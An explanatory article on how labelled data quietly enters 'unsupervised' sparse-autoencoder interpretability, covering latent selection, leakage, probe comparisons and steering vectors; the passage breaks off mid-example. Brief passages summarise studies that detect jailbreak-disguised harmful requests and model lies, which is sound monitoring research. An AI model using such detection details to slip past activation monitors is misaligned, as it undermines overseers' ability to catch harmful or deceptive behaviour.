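# Hidden Supervision in Unsupervised Interpretability: Selecting Latents and Tuning Settings on Labelled Data

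## What counts as unsupervised, and where do labels enter?

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents internally and how it produces its outputs. Its methods differ in whether a researcher must know in advance what to look for. A supervised method starts from examples that someone has already sorted into categories, such as harmful and harmless requests. The category assigned to an example is its label. An unsupervised method uses the examples without labels and looks for directions "without a predefined property list", in the words of the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

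A prominent unsupervised method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal state from a few active units out of a large set. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and work on much larger models followed. Training an SAE takes no labels, but using one generally does, because a trained SAE has thousands of unnamed units and somebody has to decide which of them matter. People may still call the whole procedure unsupervised, even though it now uses labels.

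### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation, $x$. Much of interpretability relies on the contested hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that the concept is more strongly present the further $x$ points along that direction.

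A probe is a classifier that finds such a direction from labels. In the usual version, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) takes as its baseline, a researcher records one layer's activations on a labelled dataset and fits a logistic regression to them:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The fitting adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p(x)$ is near 1 for positive examples and near 0 for negative ones. A cheaper route skips the fitting. Given a set $P$ of positive activations and a set $N$ of negative ones, the difference in means is

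$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

The product $v \cdot x$ serves as a detector for the concept. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs pushes its output towards the concept, which is one form of steering. Both methods are supervised, since someone must sort the examples before $w$ or $v$ can be computed.

An SAE has two halves. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, an encoder turns the activation into a longer vector $h$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

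$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent. When latent $j$ fires, it writes column $j$ of $W_D$, its decoder direction, into the reconstruction, and the full set of these directions is the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

This loss uses no labels. The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum of the latents' values pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active per token. The later SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, give each latent its own firing threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly, also without labels.

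Each SAE latent computes a weighted sum of $x$ plus an offset before the ReLU, just as a linear probe does before its squashing function. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. Most of the problems arise in the separate step of supplying those labels.

### Data splits and AUROC

Researchers usually divide labelled data into three parts. They use training data to fit the weights, validation data to make choices such as how strongly to penalise large weights, and test data only for the final score. Any procedure that searches for a good fit will also fit chance patterns in the examples it searched on, so only examples that were not used to fit or choose the model show how well the result carries over to new ones.

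The score for detection is most often the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\left[s(x^+) > s(x^-)\right]$$

If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The calculation doesn't use a cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless".

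### Six entry points in one pipeline

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. Some of the harmful requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Other harmful-looking texts appeared inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words. The data comprised 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and a shifted set of 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks that the training set lacked. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the shifted set; the best single SAE latent scored lower.

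In a pipeline like this one, labels can affect the SAE's training text, the choice of layer and SAE, the choice of latent, the threshold or steering strength, the choice of concepts to report, and the final score.

An SAE never sees a label during training, but people choose its training text, and labels can influence that choice. Smith and colleagues began with SAEs trained on general text, found the detection results disappointing, and fine-tuned the SAEs on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap to the probe. The score that prompted this change was computed from labels. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, went further in a similar study of prompts about bioweapons. They added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data, and detection improved on all but one of their evaluation sets. Sorting text by subject before training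 is a coarse form of labelling.

Labels can also enter through the choice of layer and SAE. Smith and colleagues chose layer 20 because probing worked most reliably there, and they compared ways of combining tokens, such as taking a latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Researchers must also choose among public SAEs with many different widths and sparsities. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2025) points out that tuning is harder in unsupervised work because there is no known answer to compare against. A researcher who already has a labelled task will therefore be tempted to use it.

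Labels enter most directly through the choice of latent. One method Smith and colleagues used ranks latents by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative training examples, which amounts to taking a difference in means inside the SAE. This is still supervision, but the labels contribute less than they do to a probe. Choosing one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, whereas training a probe sets a separate weight for every coordinate of the activation.

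A working detector needs a threshold, although computing AUROC does not, and a steering method needs a strength. Jørgensen and Hansen match latents to the topic tags that users put on forum posts. They try 19 thresholds for how often a latent must fire in a post and keep the one whose results agree best with the tags. For steering, they try 20 strengths per latent and choose one using a language model's ratings of the output. They call their pipeline supervised and exclude one layer and four of their eleven forums from the tuning.

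The choice of concepts to report is easier to miss because it can happen while a paper is being written. Jørgensen and Hansen keep the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag, so their results describe concepts that had already been matched to a good latent using the labels. This design is reasonable when a paper states it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk. It compared probes built on SAE latents with ordinary baselines on 113 labelled datasets and found the SAE probes ahead on 2.2% of them. Reporting only those datasets would make the SAE probes look consistently better than the baselines.

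Last comes the final score, which needs labels for any method at all, supervised or not.

Using labels to analyse SAE latents can also help the baseline. While looking through the latents that best separated their two classes, Smith and colleagues found one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They cleaned up such differences before training the probe. The SAE analysis may therefore partly explain why the probe, which outperformed the SAE, did well on new data, though the team thought other methods could probably have found the same flaws.

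### Hidden supervision and test-set leakage

Hidden supervision and test-set leakage are different faults. Hidden supervision means using labels in a pipeline but describing it, or comparing it with baselines, as if it used none. Test-set leakage means letting the data used for the final score influence any earlier choice. Suppose a team wants to know whether an SAE latent can detect harm, and has 800 labelled requests for development and another 200 for testing. Its study could take any of four forms.

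| | Test requests untouched until the end | Test requests guide the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Label use declared, and a probe gets the same labels** | The team picks a latent on the 800, trains a probe on the same 800, and scores both on the 200. Neither fault. | The team picks the latent and tunes the probe by their scores on the 200, and says that both used labels. Leakage only. |
| **Result presented as unsupervised** | The team picks a latent on the 800, scores it on the 200, and reports that an unsupervised method detects harm. Hidden supervision only. | The team scans every latent on the 200 and reports the best score as an unsupervised result. Both faults. |

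Leakage without hidden supervision is common outside interpretability. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reports of leakage and related errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. In civil war prediction, every paper they examined that claimed complex models outperform logistic regression failed to reproduce because of leakage. Those papers used labels openly, since their method was to learn from labelled cases.

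The reverse case comes from research on parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into nested phrases. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) studied parsers that learn from raw text but whose developers had tuned them on up to 1,700 sentences with hand-drawn parse trees. The final scores came from a separate test set. With no labels, ON-LSTM came last of the four parsers tested, scoring 39.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser found. Tuning on just 15 labelled sentences raised its score to 51.5 and put it first. Shi and colleagues then trained an ordinary supervised parser on the labels used to tune the others. With all 1,700 sentences, it scored 81.2, against 52.0 for ON-LSTM. With 15, it scored only 42.1, so unsupervised training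 helped when labels were very scarce, but by 55 sentences the supervised parser was ahead.

A little notation shows why a clean test set cures one fault and leaves the other. Let $S(j)$ be the true AUROC of latent $j$ over all requests of the relevant kind, and $\hat{S}(j)$ its measured AUROC on the 200 test requests. If the team reports the best measured score, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \hat{S}(j)\right] \;\ge\; \max_j S(j)$$

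because the maximum rewards luck as well as quality. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, put the average inflation from a similar kind of peeking at about 0.04 AUROC in a study of 2,047 tabular datasets. If the team instead picks its latent $j^*$ on the 800 development requests, luck on the test set cannot have influenced the choice, and the expected test score is exactly $S(j^*)$. The number is now honest. It measures a latent that someone found with 800 labels, though, and a fresh test set of any size would measure the same thing.

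Researchers can correct hidden supervision without new data by disclosing in the methods section how they used labels and giving the baseline access to the same labels. Disclosing leakage, however, does not make the score any less inflated.

Even careful researchers can let test data influence their choices. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking the best of many SAE probes by test score could make SAEs falsely appear to win, and they use validation data to choose between methods. But they chose SAEs with high L0 after comparing average test scores across their datasets. The effect is probably small, since the choice was coarse and rested on an average over 113 tasks. It also favoured the SAEs, which still lost the comparison.

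### When a score becomes supervision

A method uses supervision when someone chooses or changes any part of it based on scores computed from labels. Using labels only to measure accuracy does not count, since otherwise no method could remain unsupervised once it was evaluated. For example, a method is unsupervised if a researcher fixes the SAE, the layer and the latent without labels, then computes an AUROC and publishes it whatever the result. If the researcher sees an AUROC of 0.7 and tries another layer, they are using labels to choose the layer, and the method is no longer unsupervised.

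Karvonen and colleagues used *SAEBench* to score more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, several of them built on labelled concepts. They recommend it both for tracking progress and for picking the best SAE for a particular task. Tracking progress leaves the SAEs unsupervised as long as nobody adjusts them in response to the scores, but picking one for a task by its score on that task does not. One of the measures also uses labels to choose which latents to test, by comparing average activations on positive and negative examples. It therefore measures how good a latent someone with labels could find.

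Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, had made the same distinction for an older family of methods, which try to give each underlying factor in a set of images its own coordinate. They argue that the point of doing this unsupervised is that no labels are available; if there were any, one could train on them and would have to compare the result with supervised methods. They also argue that it isn't enough to show that one setting among many scores well, because this proves that a good model exists but not how to find it. The objection applies almost unchanged to SAE latents. Language-model research has had a similar problem. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, found that earlier studies credited models with learning from a handful of examples while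 using many more labelled examples to choose the prompts and settings. When they chose without those extra examples, performance dropped sharply.

### What a win or a loss against a probe means

Undisclosed labels matter because relying on labels gives up the main advantage of an unsupervised method such as an SAE, which is that it may find things nobody thought to label. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, supervised probes beat the best single SAE latent wherever labels existed, with F1 scores of 0.85 against 0.73 for helices and 0.82 against 0.51 for strands, two common structural elements. A researcher who has labels and wants a detector should probably train a probe.

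A tie between a latent and a probe means different things depending on whether anyone used labels to find the latent. If nobody did, the SAE has matched a supervised method without supervision, which would be remarkable. But if someone used the probe's own training set to pick the latent from 131,072 candidates, the tie is between two supervised detectors, one of which also required a lot of compute to train an SAE first.

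Smith and colleagues introduce their comparison of SAEs with linear probes by remarking that the probes "are supervised while SAEs are not". That is true of the SAE's training, but by their own description, the detectors they built from the SAE used the same labelled training set as the probe. The SAE therefore lost on roughly equal terms, which is a worse result for SAEs as detectors than the remark suggests. The result is much less informative about discovery. A contributor to the online discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes similar results as not very important to anyone who wants SAEs only for finding features without supervision. Companion work to the protein study, using the same SAEs, offers a possible example of such a find. It recovered a latent for a motif in kinase enzymes that was missing from the annotations in SwissProt, a standard protein database.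 Anyone relying on those annotations would have had no labels with which to train a probe for the motif.

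## What does choosing latents with labels do to concept detection?

One can measure how much of an SAE detector's accuracy comes from using labels to pick its latent by keeping the dictionary fixed and changing only the selection method.

### Three ways to rank latents

An SAE gives each latent a value at each token, so every selection rule must first reduce these to one value per latent for each text. Kantamneni and colleagues use the value at the last token. Others use the highest value in the text.

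The simplest rule then compares class averages. Let $Z_{i,j}$ be the value of latent $j$ on text $i$, $T_1$ the set of positive training texts and $T_0$ the set of negative ones. Kantamneni and colleagues score each latent by

$$d_j = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} Z_{i,j} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} Z_{i,j}\right|$$

and keep the $k$ latents with the largest $d_j$.

A second rule selects latents by AUROC. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use it in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering towards them. They take each latent's highest value in each training text, compute the AUROC of those values against the labels, and keep the latent that scores best.

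Jørgensen and Hansen rank by F1 instead. When they match latents to forum tags, they count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) at each firing threshold $\tau$, and compute

$$\mathrm{F1}^c = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag and $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference share. With $c = 1$ this is ordinary F1; the correction makes scores comparable between rare tags and common ones.

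These rules can select different latents. This invented example has four latents and six texts, three about cooking and three about other things. Each cell lists a latent's values on the three texts of one kind, in a fixed order. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, and F1 is the standard score at whichever cut-off of zero or above makes it highest.

| Latent | Cooking texts | Other texts | Difference in means (absolute) | AUROC | Best F1 |
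|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 20, 0 | 20, 10, 0 | **10** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | **0.83** | 0.80 |
| C | 7, 5, 3 | 6, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.78 | **0.86** |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 0 | 5 | 0.17 | 0 |

A has the largest difference in means only because its values are large; it also fires on two of the three other texts. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, warn about this problem and suggest dividing the difference by each latent's average value. They keep the undivided difference because they select 1,024 latents at once, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that normalising helps only below about 32 latents. B has the highest AUROC because it never fires on texts that aren't about cooking. C has the highest F1 because it fires on all three cooking texts and only one of the others.

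Latent D fires only when a text is not about cooking. It ranks second on difference in means because that formula takes the absolute value, but last on the other two scores. If its sign were flipped, its AUROC would be 0.83, as good as B's. Some studies therefore also use the labels to choose the latent's sign.

### From one latent to a trained probe

Suppose a researcher keeps C and classifies a text as cooking whenever C exceeds some cut-off. Since a latent computes the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe, the result is a classifier with one feature. Its weights come from the SAE's training, but the researcher used labels to choose the feature and the cut-off.

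When researchers use several latents, they usually fit a logistic regression to the latents' values. They use the labels both to choose the latents, which statisticians call feature selection, and to set each latent's weight, which makes the result a probe.

The weights can matter more than the latents. In the example, the two largest differences in means belong to A and D, which are poor cooking detectors individually. Give A a weight of 1 and D a weight of −3, and the cooking texts score 40, 20 and 0 while the others score −7, −8 and 0. The AUROC is 0.94, higher than for any single latent in the table, although neither A nor D stands for cooking. (All of these scores come from the six texts that guided the choice, so they would probably be lower on new ones.)

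*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates the effect of using labels to select latents from the effect of using them to train a classifier. The classifier detects hallucinations in answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. The paper ranks latents by mutual information, which measures how much a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label, and trains the classifier on the top-ranked latents. For comparison, it trains the same classifier on randomly chosen latents. Performance falls in both cases as the number of latents shrinks, but much more gradually with the label-based ranking. Selection therefore matters most for small sets of latents, which people find easiest to interpret.

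### One dictionary, with and without labels

AxBench provides the cleanest measurement of what labels add, because it scores the same SAEs with two ways of choosing the latent. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that express them. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 evaluation examples.

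The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts short descriptions of SAE latents, most of them written by language models. Each concept therefore had a latent that was supposed to represent it. In the SAE arm, the researchers used that latent as the detector. In the SAE-A arm, they ignored the description and used the 144 labelled examples to find the latent with the highest AUROC. They added this arm for fairness, since the other methods had access to the training data.

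| Detector | What the training labels determined | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | The direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | The direction | 0.940 |
| SAE-A | Which latent to use | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | A weight for each word | 0.914 |
| SAE | Nothing | 0.695 |

Choosing the latent with labels raised the AUROC by 0.222, about nine-tenths of the gap between the SAE arm and difference in means, without changing the SAE. The gain ranged from 0.156 to 0.293 across the four layers. A reader who saw only the AUROC of 0.917 and knew that SAEs train without labels could easily credit the SAE with accuracy that came from choosing the latent with labels.

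Some of the gain comes from making up for bad descriptions. If Neuronpedia describes a latent wrongly, GPT-4o-mini will use that description to write texts about something the latent does not respond to. Wu and colleagues accept that the low SAE score partly reflects the limits of automatic descriptions, which they say lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts. Better descriptions might therefore close some of the gap without labels. Apart from this problem, drawing the concepts from the SAE's own list should have helped the SAE, since the list could not include a concept that the dictionary lacked.

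SAE-A's AUROC of 0.917 is less impressive given that a bag-of-words baseline, which uses only word counts and nothing from inside the model, comes within 0.003 of it. This may be partly because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negative ones, so style as well as subject could separate the two. The evaluation set makes the two harder to separate by adding negative texts in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in a different sense. Even so, a high AUROC on this benchmark is weak evidence that the chosen latent tracks a concept's meaning.

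Wu and colleagues also tested a setting closer to real monitoring, adding 3,600 negative examples per concept so that about 1% of texts were positive. The ranking of the methods barely changed. SAE-A's latents were better detectors than SAE's, but they scored slightly lower when the researchers used them for steering.

The benchmark also contains a small case of hidden supervision outside SAEs. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Wu and colleagues compute this direction from the positive examples alone, which someone must first have separated from the negative ones. They still call its better-than-chance AUROC of 0.652 impressive for an unsupervised method. This sorting probably helped little, since they found no significant difference when they used all the examples.

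If detection depends so heavily on the search, searching another set of directions might work just as well. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) tests this. It uses 600 texts to pick one SAE feature and its sign for each class, then scores the choice on 1,200 others. It repeats the procedure on the raw singular coordinates from which the SAEs build their features, with no sparse training. The raw coordinates beat the average SAE score in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838 AUROC. Sparse training therefore added nothing to detection in this experiment, although the comparison is not perfectly matched because the two searches covered different numbers of candidates.

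### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

AxBench compares methods on synthetic text with a fixed number of examples. SAE latents might still help when labels are scarce or unreliable, since they give a classifier a shortlist of plausible concepts to start from. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their study to test this idea, using 113 datasets that each pose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on a front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball.

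Their SAE probes follow the two-step recipe of taking the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference in means, then fitting a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They compare these probes with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes and the classifiers get the same labelled examples, so this is a matched-label comparison.

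The evaluation, which they call the "quiver of arrows", imitates somebody who has several tools and must pick one before seeing the test data. Let $P$ be the set of baseline methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes. For any set of methods $M$, the researcher picks the one with the best validation score:

$$m^*(M) = \arg\max_{m \in M} \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{val}}_m$$

The value of having SAE probes available is the change in test score when they join the set:

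$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{m^*(P \cup S)} - \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{m^*(P)}$$

If a baseline has the best validation score, $\Delta$ is zero. If an SAE probe has the best validation score but does worse than the baseline on the test data, $\Delta$ is negative. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may slightly disadvantage SAEs, because adding several SAE probes creates several chances for a lucky validation score. But the best SAE probe also lost to the best baseline in a direct comparison.

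With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The team then tried four harder regimes:

- For data scarcity, they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024.
- For class imbalance, they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%.
- For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation labels were then wrong too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.
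- For covariate shift, meaning that the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, they used eight datasets with changes such as translation into another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. When examples were scarce, the researchers often selected an SAE probe, but this was partly because several methods had perfect validation scores on so few examples and the researchers broke ties in the SAE's favour. The results for standard conditions, scarcity, imbalance and noise also held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different family of SAEs.

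Later papers sometimes describe this study's results as more favourable to SAE probes than they were. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) cites it as finding that SAE probes rarely win "except in specific regimes", and lists all four. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage in those regimes and found wins on individual datasets, but no average advantage.

One individual result does show a benefit of relying on labels only lightly. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and many of its labels are wrong. When the team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. The team compared a single latent, a probe on 128 latents and ordinary logistic regression, all based on the faulty labels. The three were about equally accurate overall when judged by the corrected labels, but on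 just the mislabelled sentences, the single latent did best and logistic regression worst. This is probably because a classifier with thousands of weights can fit some of the mistakes, while choosing one latent leaves little room to learn them. The single latent was no better at exposing the faulty labels, since the sentences on which logistic regression most confidently disagreed with the labels also turned out to be mostly ungrammatical.

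### New kinds of text

A sparse detector could also do better on unfamiliar data. A dense probe uses every coordinate of the activation, so it can pick up many accidental differences between the classes, while a detector built on a few meaningful latents might respond mainly to the concept. Smith and colleagues expected this when they set up the harmful-request study described earlier, which included held-out jailbreaks and new data sources.

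They found the opposite. A single latent could not fit even the training set. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and with about 20 the SAE probe fitted the training data and was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. But it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted set. Ranking latents by difference in means gave much the same results as fitting a penalised regression and keeping the latents with non-zero weights.

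Kantamneni and colleagues found the cause of one such failure, in the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a text. A latent with the automatic description "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments" had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original test set. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Because the training texts were all in English, a latent for living rooms and a latent for the English words would both have fit the labels, and the description fit both too. The team also had a language model rank each probe's latents by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This helped on two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the loss from the shift.

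Better latent selection could not recover the information that the SAE itself loses. Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activation $x$, which removes latent selection from the experiment. This lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar data. On shifted data, it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with one fine-tuned on chat. The lost information therefore seems to matter mainly on unfamiliar text.

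In other models the information is still present but spread over many latents. In the protein study *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*, a probe trained on all latents together recovered about 97% of the F1 of a probe on the raw activations in one part of the model and about 82% in another, although the best single latents fell well short. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's validation criteria for that task.

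Smith and colleagues suggest that concepts such as harmful intent may not be single directions in the model, in which case no SAE should be expected to have a latent for them. They also suggest that their SAEs may have missed the relevant directions, or may represent accidental cues as clearly as real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removes the uncertainty about the model by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. It matches each latent to the true direction it most resembles and tests how well the latent detects that direction. None of the SAE designs tested detected the directions perfectly, and the benchmark reproduces the weak probing results found in language models. SAEs can thus fall short as detectors even when every concept is a single direction.

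### Results in favour of SAE features

The best-documented positive result comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They sum each latent's values over all the tokens in a text, convert the total to 1 if it exceeds 1 and to 0 otherwise, and train a logistic regression on all the latents, with no latent selection. On detecting toxic text in several languages, this classifier had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 across different amounts of training data, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the model's activations and 0.75 to 0.80 for a version that used only the latents with the largest differences in means.

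Both sides had the same labels, so hidden supervision does not explain the advantage. The paper states clearly that it trains a classifier, although it also uses the term "zero-shot classification", which normally implies no labelled training examples for the task. The two sides' inputs did differ, because the SAE features summarised every token while the baseline probe used only the last one. The ranking also depends on how the results are summarised. When the researchers averaged over languages and layers in the transfer tests, the small selected sets of latents had a higher mean F1 than the full set, and their scores varied less.

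Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much such a mismatch can matter. On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes that used only the last token rarely beat the baselines. When they let the SAE probes take each latent's highest value across the text, while the baselines still used the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets. They then gave the baselines a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

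$$s(X) = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training fits both $q$, which sets how much each token counts, and $v$, which detects the concept. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Converting latents to 0 or 1, as Gallifant and colleagues did, made the SAE probes worse.

This doesn't prove that token pooling produced the multilingual result. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the two studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines, and that nobody has isolated which difference matters. It concludes that SAE features can classify well and still have little advantage over strong probes.

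Labels enter more often in Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, who report state-of-the-art detection of factual errors by Gemma 2 9B. They first use examples already sorted into factual and hallucinated to find the layers where the two diverge most. Within those layers they score each latent by how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer and away from the correct one:

$$C_i = s_i \; w_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

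where $s_i$ is the latent's value, $w_i$ its decoder direction, and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and $u_{\text{correct}}$ are the directions that make the model produce each answer. Computing this requires knowing both answers. They keep the 100 latents with the highest average score over the training set and fit a logistic regression to the hallucination labels. Labels thus determine the layers, the latents and the weights. A lead over other detectors counts in favour of the SAE only to the extent that those detectors also had the labelled answers, and the most informative opponent would be a dense probe on the same layers.

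*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for deception, with SAE features and ordinary activations taken from the same data and the same layer of Gemma 2 27B. The SAE features performed as well as the activations or slightly worse on most datasets. The exception was a set of lies told under pressure to avoid harm, where the SAE features improved some probes, perhaps by separating deception from the model's other responses to dangerous subjects.

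The largest gain for SAE features comes from a setting where nobody can rank latents by comparing classes. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* trains only on safe texts and treats unsafe ones as anomalies. Knowing that the training texts are safe is a kind of label, but it provides no examples of unsafe text. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, switching one anomaly detector from the model's activations to SAE latents raised its mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806.

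## When is a sparse autoencoder steering vector a supervised one?

Labels can shape a steering vector more than they shape a one-latent detector. Many SAE steering methods combine dozens or hundreds of latents, using labels both to choose the latents and to set their weights. The resulting vector is supervised. It is also closely related to the ordinary difference in means, and the exact relationship can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

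### Building the vector

The standard supervised method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses a contrast set, which is two groups of texts sorted by whether they show the concept. It steers with the difference in means $v$ between the two groups' activations.

SAE versions compare latents instead. Let $\bar{h}_j^P$ and $\bar{h}_j^N$ be the average value of latent $j$ on the positive and negative texts, and let $\Delta_j = \bar{h}_j^P - \bar{h}_j^N$. The researcher scores every latent by $|\Delta_j|$ or some other measure of how much the classes differ, keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ highest-scoring latents, and adds up their decoder directions $d_j$ with weights $w_j$:

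$$v_S = \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, d_j$$

Morise (2026) gives a simple version, called SAE-CAA, in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. It sets $w_j = \Delta_j$, keeps a fixed number of the largest positive differences and a fixed number of the most negative ones, and scales the result to length one. The SAE supplies the directions to choose from, and the contrast set determines which latents enter the vector, with what sign and in what proportion.

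The subtraction has to come after the encoding. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied the reverse order, in which a researcher computes $v$ first and then encodes it. Subtracting removes the components that all activations share, so $v$ is unlike the encoder's training data. The encoder's offset $b_E$ then outweighs $v$, and some latents fire because of the offset alone. They showed this by encoding a vector of zeros, which also made latents fire. Making $v$ longer did not solve the problem.

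### Keeping every latent

Write $\varepsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. By definition,

$$x = \sum_j h_j(x)\, d_j + b_D + \varepsilon(x)$$

Average this over the positive texts, average it over the negative texts, and subtract. The decoder's offset $b_D$ cancels:

$$v = \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j + (\bar{\varepsilon}_P - \bar{\varepsilon}_N)$$

Rearranging gives the limiting case, in which $S$ contains every latent and each weight is $\Delta_j$:

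$$\sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j = v - (\bar{\varepsilon}_P - \bar{\varepsilon}_N)$$

The full SAE vector is therefore the difference in means of the raw activations, minus the difference in mean reconstruction error. This holds for any SAE with a linear decoder, even one with random directions, so it is not evidence about the quality of the latents. If the SAE reconstructs both classes well, keeping every latent gives approximately the difference in means. Anything the SAE adds must come from leaving out latents, weighting them differently, or discarding the reconstruction error.

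In an invented two-dimensional example, the positive texts have a mean activation of (9, 8) and the negative texts (3, 6), so the difference in means is (6, 2). The dictionary has three latents and a decoder offset of zero.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Mean on positive texts | Mean on negative texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 5 | 5 |

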